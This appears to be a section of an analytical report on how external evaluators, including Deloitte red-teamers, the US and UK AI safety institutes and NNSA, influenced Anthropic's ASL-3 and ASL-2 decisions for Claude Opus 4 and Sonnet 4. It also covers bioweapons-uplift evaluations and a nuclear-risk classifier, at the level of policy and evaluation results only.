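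The red-teaming was only partly independent of the other tests, because Deloitte also worked on three of them. If its specialists misjudged which steps are hardest for a novice, the same mistake could have affected the trial's rubric, the knowledge questions, the virology tasks and the red-teamers' opinion.

### The virology tasks

Anthropic apparently ran and scored the two long-form virology tasks itself. In each, the model works through a long process that includes designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols. It succeeds fully only if it completes every subtask accurately. As before, a score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 threshold and a score above 80% rules it in.

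Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic allowed five attempts at each task. It scored one task by the best attempt and the other by "pass@5", which usually means the chance of at least one success in five tries. Allowing five attempts tends to raise the scores, which is appropriate for a test meant to rule out danger.

This test could not rule out the threshold for either model. Opus 4 scored 83%, which is also above the 80% rule-in mark. Anthropic defines a score above that mark as positive evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its "level of concern", and it did not say whether a model has to exceed 80% on both tasks to rule ASL-3 in.

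Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". This is true, but keeping a model at ASL-2 requires evidence that it is safely below the threshold. These scores were in the range where Anthropic had to look for that evidence elsewhere.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored in the middle range, at 69.7%, and stayed at ASL-2. That published score is higher than either of Sonnet 4's, yet Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 card that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than its predecessor. Anthropic had presumably changed the task or the scoring. As with the acquisition trial, readers cannot compare the numbers in successive cards to tell how much a model has improved.

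### The question sets and the DNA test

Results on SecureBio's virology questions did not support keeping either model at ASL-2. Both models beat the experts' average of 22.1%, which Anthropic used as its threshold. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower. Anthropic has said that within a year, Claude went from below world-class experts on the test to comfortably above them.

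Anthropic called the test saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the highest score they knew of, by OpenAI's o3, was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. They disagreed partly because they used "saturated" differently. Anthropic meant that the test could no longer show a model to be safe, which is compatible with Ho and Berg's point that it could still measure progress. Ho and Berg also thought the test was a better measure of real biological risk than LAB-Bench, because SecureBio had designed it around practical knowledge that is hard to find in publications. On that view, the result was a reason for concern about Sonnet 4 as well as Opus 4.

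The results on the 33 knowledge questions suggested the opposite. The graders compared the models' answers with those of human novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with relevant PhDs. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did better than the experts on 17 questions, short of the 27 that Anthropic required. Their score was slightly lower than the 18 that Anthropic now reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score in the earlier card was 17.

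This result offers limited reassurance. Anthropic said that human grading made the scores unreliable, and the result doesn't explain why the two models ended up at different levels. The bar of 27 is also very high. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, called it absurd, along with the bars for the acquisition trial. The ASL-3 threshold concerns help for people with basic training, and a model that beats PhD-level specialists on half the questions could plausibly give such people a lot of help.

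On LAB-Bench, Anthropic required human-level performance on four sets of questions. Opus 4 reached it on protocols, DNA sequences and molecular cloning but was far below it on reading scientific figures. Sonnet 4 came close to human level. So neither model met the bar, but there are two reasons to give this little weight:

- Anthropic ran the questions without search or bioinformatics tools, although US AISI had found in 2024 that such tools greatly improved Claude's answers about sequences.
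- Anthropic had declared the same test saturated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no longer valid for ruling anything out. As Stein-Perlman noted, it did not repeat or explain this in the Claude 4 card.

The DNA test gave a clearer negative result. SecureBio built it to test whether a model can produce designs that would both work and get past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The models' designs did one or the other but never both. This was reassuring about one important step in obtaining a pathogen, although someone might obtain one in other ways.

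### The joint US and UK tests of Claude Opus 4

US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic published no results from the test. It wrote that their evaluations "complement our internal safety testing", which does not show whether the institutes found anything worrying or whether the officers relied on their findings.

The institutes and Anthropic had disclosed more about earlier models. The institutes published their scores for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some of them on the website of NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that the institutes' analysis had informed its determination. It listed "third-party assessments" among its sources of evidence in the Claude 4 system card, but didn't say what they contributed. Ho and Berg, writing in June 2025, knew of published results from the institutes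 for only two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The institutes may have considerably influenced the Opus 4 decision. They had tested earlier Claude models, so they could have judged how much had changed, and they may have used methods or information that Anthropic lacked. But without their results or the date Anthropic received them, outsiders can't tell whether the institutes supported ASL-3, doubted it was necessary, or had no firm opinion.

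Anthropic mentions only Opus 4 in connection with this joint test. If the institutes did not test Sonnet 4, Deloitte's red-teamers were the only outsiders named in the card who independently judged whether that model could safely stay at ASL-2.

### Whether outside judgement moved Claude Opus 4 to ASL-3

Anthropic featured outside testers prominently in its explanation. It cited stronger performance on the virus tasks, "more concerning behavior in expert red-teaming sessions", better use of tools, and partners' reports that the model was qualitatively different. These findings supported ASL-3, but it is less clear whether Anthropic could have kept Opus 4 at ASL-2 without them.

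Even without the red-teamers' opinions, Anthropic probably could not have ruled out the need for ASL-3. It would still have had an uplift result close to its limit, a virology score above its rule-in threshold, and better-than-expert answers to SecureBio's questions. The uplift trial depended on Deloitte's grading, but even without it, the virology tasks would have left serious doubt. Anthropic had also decided before the launch to release Opus 4 under ASL-3, so it was not relying on the red-teamers to persuade it.

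A reassuring report from Deloitte might have made the decision less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored too high on the virology tasks to rule out the threshold, and Deloitte's opinion helped justify ASL-2 for that model. But Opus 4 had crossed the upper mark on one task, and its uplift over the control group was larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's under the same rubric. Anthropic would have needed a strong reason to set both results aside.

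Working from the public evidence, Ho and Berg also largely agreed that Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 abilities, even though they thought the evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons was weak. They reasoned that a low test score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because a question set cannot reproduce the difficulties of real laboratory work. Opus 4's high scores therefore did not settle whether it had ASL-3 abilities, and under Anthropic's policy that uncertainty is enough for the higher level.

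Sceptics have two main objections to this. Making a weapon takes hands-on skill that people learn only by practising, which a written plan does not test. It also takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some force but not enough to dismiss the risk. For example, some people already have access to laboratories, and virologists do not seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles. Anthropic was also uncertain and had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. Until such studies produced results, Anthropic could use these objections to argue that Opus 4 might be safe, but not to rule out the danger.

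Other companies soon took a similar position on their own models. According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic over the preceding three months in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. These companies did not rely on Deloitte's view of Opus 4, which makes it more likely that Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion without it.

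### How Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

The Sonnet 4 decision was harder to support, and Deloitte's opinion seems to have mattered more to it. Anthropic gave three main reasons in its summary of the case for ASL-2. Sonnet 4 had improved much less than Opus 4 on some virology tasks. Deloitte had found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. Novices in the acquisition trial had gained less from Sonnet 4 than from Opus 4.

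Each of these reasons compares Sonnet 4 with another model, but the policy requires comparing it with the threshold. Stein-Perlman made this criticism at the time, noting that Anthropic repeatedly called Sonnet 4 less capable than Opus 4, which "doesn't mean that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities". He also complained that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its marks meant or which tests the decision depended on.

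The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more useful, because Anthropic had already determined that this model was far enough from the threshold, and a model that is no more dangerous should get the same result. But the earlier determination had relied partly on Deloitte, and Anthropic had warned at the time that its next model might well need ASL-3. A series of small improvements can also take a model over a threshold without any one of them looking important. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing a different biology test. The Sonnet models did eventually reach the point of concern, and Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

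Anthropic described Sonnet 4's margin below the ASL-3 thresholds more confidently than its tests justified. It wrote in a footnote to the report on the new safeguards that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". But the model had exceeded the 50% mark on both virology tasks and beaten the expert average on SecureBio's questions, the threshold Anthropic had set for that test. The claim is plausible for the acquisition trial and the knowledge questions, but not for the results as a whole.

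Deloitte's red-teaming was the only evidence that directly addressed whether releasing Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 would increase the risk. Without it, the main evidence for ASL-2 would have been a trial of an earlier, probably weaker snapshot. Anthropic would also have had the DNA test, which covers a single step. It could have added the knowledge questions, whose grading it distrusted, and LAB-Bench, which it had previously rejected for this purpose.

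On the published evidence, outside judgement counted for more in keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 than in moving Opus 4 to the higher level. If Deloitte had reported a substantially increased risk from Sonnet 4, as it did for Opus 4, ASL-2 would have been very difficult to defend under a policy that requires a positive case for the lower level. The virology tasks had already left the question open, and Anthropic would have had to explain why the remaining tests justified overruling its own biosecurity specialists. A favourable report on Opus 4, by contrast, would probably not have been enough to keep that model at ASL-2.

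This conclusion is about how well Anthropic could justify its decisions, and the officers may have weighed the findings differently in private. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, though it shared its complete assessment with its red-teaming and pre-deployment testing partners. The unpublished results could contain a stronger case for Sonnet 4. Anthropic might also have accepted a weaker case because the filters in the ASL-3 safeguards sometimes blocked legitimate requests and needed additional computing power.

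## Claude Opus 4: whether the ASL-3 decision had already been made

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, but it had already planned the stronger protections. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic wrote that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet it had decided to "preemptively implement enhanced protections for our next, most advanced model", even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

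The plan makes it unlikely that outside testers persuaded Anthropic to use the ASL-3 safeguards. They may still have influenced its formal finding that it could not rule out Opus 4 having passed the weapons threshold, because that finding, unlike the plan, required testing the model.

### From February to May 2025

Anthropic has not published the date on which it adopted the plan. The events around it are easier to place:

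- February: Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. In the system card, Anthropic warned that its next model might well need ASL-3 and wrote that it had "already made significant progress towards ASL-3 readiness".
- 19 March: In Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the company wrote that its models were "getting closer" to the ASL-3 threshold and that it was investing more to have the safeguards ready in time.
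- 31 March: Anthropic issued Version 2.1 of the RSP, which clarified which capability thresholds would call for more than ASL-3.
- 14 May: Anthropic issued Version 2.2, which reduced the range of insiders that ASL-3 security has to stop.
- May, on an unspecified day before the launch: Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine, "We're trying to be proactively prepared." The company was then finalising its safety measures, according to Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025).
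- 22 May: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic's report on the safeguards places the ASL-3 decision after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its launch-day announcement for Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had foreseen the possibility in February and then "proactively decided" on ASL-3 "in the lead up to releasing Claude Opus 4". Both descriptions fit any date between the two launches. A decision in early March would have come before most of the testing of Opus 4, while one in May could have followed the outside red-teaming. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* places the decision "during the development of the model", which is no more precise.

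According to the system card, Anthropic trained Opus 4 partly on web pages from as late as March 2025, so the finished model cannot have existed when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Staff tested Opus 4 at several points during training and may have had some early scores when the company adopted its plan. But neither of Anthropic's two stated reasons for the plan depends on a result from Opus 4. The company wanted to be able to apply the protections before it might have to, and it wanted to start early because it expected to need several attempts to get them right.

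Anthropic acted on the plan well before the launch. It had outsiders attack the ASL-3 filters while they were guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that did not require them. The 14 May amendment to the RSP also suggests that Anthropic expected to apply ASL-3 soon. Before the amendment, the RSP excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Afterward, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, so the change would otherwise have had little immediate use.

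Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to the timing of the amendment. He wrote in *Claude 4 You* (2025) that it looked as though Anthropic was not quite going to meet the standard in time or had decided that meeting it would cost too much. Anthropic called the revision minor, and no public evidence proves his suspicion. If he was right, Anthropic had committed to ASL-3 by mid-May and was adjusting the requirements to fit.

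The decision did not surprise people who followed the company. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a review of the February model, has a section headed "ASL-3 is Coming Soon, and With That Comes Actual Risk".

### Applying the safeguards and making the finding

The RSP sets a minimum, so Anthropic can apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model, and the plan relied on this. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the policy allows it to "err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

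The finding was a judgement about what Opus 4 could do. Once Anthropic had made it, Version 2.2 of the policy required ASL-3. Anthropic had intended to apply ASL-3 anyway, and did so at launch.

Anthropic's own explanations blur this distinction. It wrote in the system card that its failure to rule out ASL-3 "led to our precautionary decision" to deploy Opus 4 with the stronger protections. Its report on the safeguards puts the decision before the test results. Both accounts can be true if the company first planned to use the stronger protections and its officers later made the formal determination. The system card does not mention the earlier step.

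Some coverage also equated applying ASL-3 safeguards with finding that the model had reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely described Opus 4 as "reaching ASL-3" and accused Anthropic of breaking a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A commenter asked how that differed from Anthropic treating the model as if it had reached ASL-3, and whether the company had therefore technically kept its promise. Anthropic's spokesperson instead argued that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

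The plan may also have been less firm than it appears. Anthropic said that it would protect its next model even if it had "not yet determined" that the protections were necessary. That covers a model whose abilities are uncertain, but not clearly one that tests have shown to be safely below the threshold. Both of Anthropic's reasons for the plan would still have applied to such a model, since it could have practised running the safeguards on it. But Anthropic also said that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. A clear result before the launch might have led it to drop them straight away.

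Anthropic had no advance plan for Claude Sonnet 4. It had promised the enhanced protections only for its most advanced model, so it had to determine Sonnet 4's level by testing. Releasing Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 also made it easier to apply the protections to Opus 4. Mowshowitz noted that customers who found the filters on Opus 4 too annoying could switch to Sonnet 4, and he estimated the extra computing cost of the safeguards at around 1%.

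### The case that outsiders shaped the outcome

The best evidence for outside influence is Anthropic's own explanation. In explaining why it was implementing ASL-3, the company's safeguards report cited Opus 4's better results on some CBRN-related tasks and the red-teaming partners' remark that the model "performed qualitatively differently" from any they had tested. Anthropic also included the remark in the system card's conclusions about the release decision, just before explaining that Sonnet 4 had improved less.

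Anthropic may have learned something from the remark that it could not learn from its test scores, which measure how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. Specialists who question a model for days can notice that it has begun to work differently, for example by connecting steps that earlier models handled separately. Anthropic has not said what the partners noticed. Some of the partners may also have tested other companies' models, which would have given them a comparison that Anthropic's staff could not easily make.

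Specialists' opinions are also more useful when the scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to its thresholds. The officers had to decide about Opus 4 before that work was finished, and a strong impression from experienced testers could reasonably have made them less willing to call the model safe.

As published, however, this remark from unnamed partners is thin evidence, and Anthropic does not say when they made it. A model can also be different without being more dangerous. The remark was probably about weapons, since it directly follows a sentence about CBRN tasks in the safeguards report, but Anthropic does not say so. In Anthropic's broader summary of the outside red-teaming, the partners found Opus 4 more accurate and thorough on some bioweapons topics but still poor in other key parts of the process.

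Anthropic may have quoted the partners for other reasons, since outside agreement makes a company's decision look more credible whether or not it affected the decision. The remark shows that Anthropic considered the partners' view worth publishing, but it does not show that the officers were undecided until they heard it.

### The case that outsiders confirmed it

On the other reading, the outsiders supported a conclusion that Anthropic would have reached without them. Anthropic had planned to use the ASL-3 safeguards, and its own tests, some of which outsiders had helped write, had already failed to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

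Anthropic's description of its testing priorities supports this reading. It wrote in the system card that it had focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4. If the company already intended to use ASL-3 for that model, it had little reason to spend time ruling it out, but it still had to rule out ASL-4 before releasing the model under ASL-3. However, Anthropic wrote this description after the testing, so it may reflect the results as well as the staff's original aims.

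The wording of the safeguards report offers weak further support. Anthropic begins with the results on CBRN tasks, then introduces the partners' remark with "Moreover", as if it were an additional point. But people also use "moreover" to introduce a reason they consider equally important.

The report's abstract does not show that the outsiders' findings were unimportant, although it seems to offer better evidence of this. Anthropic says there that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because of Opus 4's superior performance on "key RSP evaluations", and it does not mention the partners. But Anthropic counts expert red-teaming as an RSP evaluation. It says so in the system card, and in a footnote to the safeguards report it includes the red-teaming sessions among its RSP results.

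In its launch-day announcement, Anthropic explained the decision without mentioning outside testers. It cited the pace of progress, its earlier warning about future models, and the benefit of refining the protections before it needed them. These reasons would have supported the plan equally well if no outsider had tested Opus 4.

Kaplan also emphasised Anthropic's own work in his interview with TIME. He said someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He also said Anthropic was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, but felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". He did not mention the red-teamers' opinions in any of his quoted remarks.

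Perrigo wrote that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices "in internal testing". He was paraphrasing Kaplan, so the phrase may not be Kaplan's own. Later in the article, Perrigo described trials in which Opus 4 helped novices significantly more than Google search or earlier models did, and noted that biosecurity experts graded them. Those graders came from Deloitte. "Internal" seems to mean that Anthropic organised the testing, although outsiders took part.

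The two cases are possible readings of Anthropic's documents, but no named author appears to have argued either in full. Mowshowitz came closest to arguing the second. He praised Anthropic for being willing to prepare and trigger ASL-3 without waiting for "something glaring or a smoking gun". But he was contrasting caution with a demand for proof, and he did not compare the influence of outside testers with that of Anthropic's staff. Lovely wrote that "safety evaluators", which could mean outsiders, had found that Opus 4 might help novices build bioweapons, but he also repeated TIME's phrase about internal testing.

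The evidence that outside testers confirmed Anthropic's decisions rather than changed them is much stronger for the safeguards than for the finding, because Anthropic had decided on the safeguards in advance for reasons unrelated to any tester's report. Outside opinion was one of the grounds Anthropic gave for the finding, and it probably made the officers more confident, but they had enough other grounds to reach the finding without it.

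### If the outside reports had been missing or reassuring

The table gives the likely outcomes if outsiders had reported nothing, or had reported that Opus 4 was no more dangerous than its predecessor. "Reports" here means the outsiders' own opinions of the model, not their work writing or grading Anthropic's tests.

| Situation | ASL-3 safeguards at launch? | Finding that Anthropic could not rule out the threshold? |
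|---|---|---|
| No outside reports | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Reassuring outside reports, same results on Anthropic's tests | Very probably | Probably, but with less confidence |
| Reassuring outside reports and reassuring results on Anthropic's tests | Uncertain | No |

In the first situation, Anthropic would have had fewer reasons for concern but no more of the safety evidence it needed for ASL-2. The virology and uplift results would still have prevented an ASL-2 determination, and the plan would not have changed.

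Reassuring reports would have affected the finding more, because they would have contradicted the test scores. Anthropic might have described its doubts more mildly, or looked harder for a way to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 after the launch. But conflicting evidence would still have left Anthropic uncertain about the model, and the plan was meant for that situation. Anthropic had also just finished building the safeguards, and it probably would not have left them off its most advanced model just because one group of testers was less worried than its own staff.

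The third situation is uncertain because of the gap in the plan's wording. Anthropic might have used ASL-3 anyway for practice, or it might have decided that the filters were not worth the inconvenience to customers. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told TIME. Outside reports could have affected which safeguards Opus 4 had at launch here, but only because Anthropic's own tests had also come out well.

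Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could accept a worrying report from outside testers without postponing Opus 4. Otherwise, a finding that it could not rule out ASL-3 could have forced a delay, and the company would have had a strong financial interest in a reassuring report. Anthropic argues that the RSP gives it a commercial reason to prepare early in this way, since it could lose customers while a model waits for its protections.

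Outsiders may have had more influence on the plan itself, through their earlier work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic wrote in its March post that its biology research was one reason it thought its models were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold. That research included the outside red-teaming and the trial with SepalAI's participants.

Even here, the outside testers were probably not essential. In the safeguards report, Anthropic attributed its expectations about future models to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement on weapons-related tasks and the general pace of progress. Staff who could see scores rising from one model to the next could have formed the same expectations on their own. Anthropic had also begun building ASL-3 safeguards before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

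### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

At launch, Anthropic called ASL-3 a provisional measure for Opus 4. It was still evaluating whether the standard was "truly necessary" and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if the older protections turned out to be enough.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would probably conclude that it did not need ASL-3 quite yet, and argued that lowering the level would then show the system working as designed. In his view, an organisation should sometimes apply too much security and later relax it, because otherwise it is not applying enough.

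Anthropic does not seem to have published a conclusion either way. Its September 2025 post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* still described ASL-3 for Opus 4 as precautionary. The company had so far applied the filters only to the Opus 4 family, the models for which it could not rule out meaningful help to attackers. It also wrote that it had "benefited immensely" from the insights of CAISI and UK AISI, but did not say whether either institute had a view on Opus 4's level.

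The main gap in the evidence was laboratory work, which the acquisition trial did not test because it assessed written plans. In 2024, Anthropic had run a small pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols in a real laboratory, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Claude did not measurably help, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without it. Anthropic took this as a sign that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to support a firm conclusion, and it took place before Opus 4 existed.

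Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The study would test whether AI could help non-experts do laboratory work at an expert level, with enough participants to measure the effect more reliably. The group without AI would also show how much a lack of practical skill held people back. Of the outside work Anthropic has described, this study had the best chance of clarifying whether a model like Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

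When Anthropic introduced Version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026, it wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial, apparently the same one, but that "results remain ambiguous". These studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a clear answer about one model might come too late to guide decisions about the next.

Anthropic called its position on biological risk a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. More generally, it had "substantial uncertainty" about whether models that had approached its thresholds had definitively crossed them. It did not say whether Opus 4 was one of those models, but the description matches what it had said about Opus 4 nine months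 earlier.

This uncertainty was enough to keep the safeguards in place, because Anthropic needed positive evidence of safety to remove them. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it acknowledged that its uncertainty had made that case weak.

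## Nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons: relying on government testers

The published case for putting Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 was about biology, but the weapons threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Anthropic had no tests of its own for these three, and wrote in the Claude 4 system card that it relied on partners to assess them. Its list of "CBRN evaluations" for ASL-3 contains only biology tests.

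Anthropic relied on government testers for chemical weapons because it chose to concentrate on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It had less choice with nuclear weapons, where it has said that the sensitivity of the information makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone. Its staff could write questions about nuclear weapons, but without access to classified information they could not reliably judge how dangerous the answers were.

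### What NNSA tested, and when

NNSA, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, formally partnered with Anthropic in February 2024 and apparently began testing two months later. According to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. The pilot was to continue until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

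Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. NNSA seems to have tested both models after Anthropic had set their levels, so its findings could not have influenced those determinations. The findings could still have led Anthropic to raise a level later, but it did not. They could also have shaped its expectations of later models.

It is unclear whether NNSA tested the Claude 4 models before their release. In the system card, Anthropic described NNSA's work as a continuing evaluation of "our AI models" and did not name the models or give any test dates. If NNSA tested Opus 4 only after its release, Anthropic would have had to rely on results from older models.

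NNSA's results are unpublished, and even the officers who set the level could presumably see only a score or a rating, not the questions and answers behind it, so they could not check NNSA's reasoning as they could check Deloitte's grading of the bioweapons plans. Anthropic has not said whether it agreed with NNSA in advance which result would count as reaching the threshold.

### The institutes' chemical-risk analysis

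Anthropic covered the outside evidence on chemical weapons in half a sentence of the Claude 4 system card. It wrote that "chemical risk analysis" by UK AISI and US AISI informed its views. The phrase could mean that the institutes tested the new models for chemical risk, or that they studied the risk from AI systems in general.

The analysis may have come from the institutes' joint test of Opus 4, but that test may not have included Sonnet 4. The institutes' earlier publications don't help identify the source either, because the results they released for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet included no chemistry tests.

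### When the only evidence is unpublished

In biology, Anthropic had worrying scores of its own, so it is hard to tell whether Deloitte's opinion changed anything. Anthropic had no internal nuclear results for NNSA's findings to confirm. If NNSA had reported that a model could significantly help someone build a nuclear weapon, the officers would have had no test of their own to weigh against that report. If NNSA's findings were reassuring, they were the only direct evidence that the model was below the nuclear part of the threshold. Without them, Anthropic would have had only general arguments, such as the difficulty of obtaining weapons-grade uranium or plutonium.

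For Opus 4, this evidence could hardly have affected the move to ASL-3, which the biology results already justified. It could have affected the decision against ASL-4, since that threshold concerns help for state weapons programmes, including nuclear ones. Anthropic's published reasons for ruling out ASL-4 all concerned biology.

The evidence mattered more for Sonnet 4, because the case for keeping it at ASL-2 had to cover all four kinds of weapon. The published case covers only "bioweapons-related capabilities". Evidence on nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons had to come from NNSA and the institutes, and Anthropic has not said that any of them tested Sonnet 4. A warning from one of them could have changed the level even if every biology test had been reassuring.

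There is no direct evidence that any of them gave such a warning, and the design of the ASL-3 safeguards suggests that they did not. Anthropic wrote in its report on those safeguards that the new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons and that it was considering extending them to "some other CBRN threats". The classifiers also often blocked simple chemical questions, such as one about the formula for the nerve agent sarin, but Anthropic had not designed them to. ASL-3 safeguards have to protect against the specific capability that caused concern, so filters for biological weapons alone would not have been enough for a model that could significantly help with nuclear or chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore probably did not think in May 2025 that Opus 4 had reached the threshold in those areas.

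This inference assumes that Anthropic followed its policy, which published results would let outsiders check, among other things. NNSA has good reasons to keep its questions and detailed findings secret. But Anthropic could probably say which models NNSA tested, and whether the tests came before release, without revealing anything useful to a weapon-maker.

### The nuclear classifier

The partnership's most visible product is a classifier that flags signs of nuclear weapons development in conversations with Claude. It was already running on some of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025. Anthropic and NNSA had begun working on safeguards after a year of red-teaming, so probably in the spring of 2025, around the time Anthropic was preparing to release Opus 4.

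They had to build the classifier without exchanging classified information or users' conversations:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number at more than 300.
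4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether it had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If Anthropic used about 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags as many as 4% of harmless nuclear conversations could plausibly flag none of those 80.

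Real traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful conversations, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than true ones. After deployment, Anthropic found that the classifier had wrongly flagged conversations that were only about current events during a period of heightened news about the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, showed that they were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

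The test may also have overstated the classifier's performance. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the artificial prompts for training as well as testing, and classifiers usually do better on material that resembles their training data. Anthropic called the results preliminary and the deployment experimental.

In Matthew Gault's article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise that Claude would not help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

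If she is right, Claude may never have come near the nuclear part of the threshold, and NNSA's findings were probably reassuring. But a model without secret documents might still help someone by explaining and combining public information. NNSA's experts were well placed to judge how much this could help, but their conclusions are not public.

The classifier does not reveal them either, because it identifies what a user seems to be trying to do, not how much Claude could help. NNSA might have proposed the indicators because it found Claude's answers worrying, or as a precaution against more capable models. Its work clearly changed Anthropic's safeguards, but Anthropic has never linked the classifier to an AI Safety Level determination.

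### Later models

Anthropic kept the arrangement with NNSA in its system cards for the rest of 2025, while its account of chemical risk became shorter.

| Models | Chemical weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | No internal tests; some mitigations; analysis by UK AISI and US AISI | No internal tests; NNSA evaluates, results unpublished |
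| Claude Sonnet 4.5, autumn 2025 | No internal tests; some mitigations | As before |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | No internal tests; monitoring | As before |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, autumn 2026 | Assessed together with biological weapons | Not mentioned in Anthropic's public summaries |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* omits the reference to the institutes' chemical analysis. Anthropic still wrote that it relied on partners to assess chemical weapons, but it no longer named any partner for that work. The institutes may have continued their chemical analysis. Anthropic reported that CAISI and UK AISI had examined Opus 4.5 for CBRN risks before its release, but did not say whether this included chemical risks.

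The missing evidence mattered less for these two models because Anthropic had placed both under ASL-3 based on their biology results. A finding that either could help a novice make a chemical or nuclear weapon would have called for broader safeguards but not a higher level. To raise the level, a government tester would have had to find that a model could substantially help a state weapons programme.

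In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 without pre-release testing by government partners because it was not a frontier model. If Anthropic still had no nuclear tests of its own, it must have inferred the model's nuclear risk from results on other models. That is reasonable when a stronger model has already done well, but the results for the stronger models were also unpublished.

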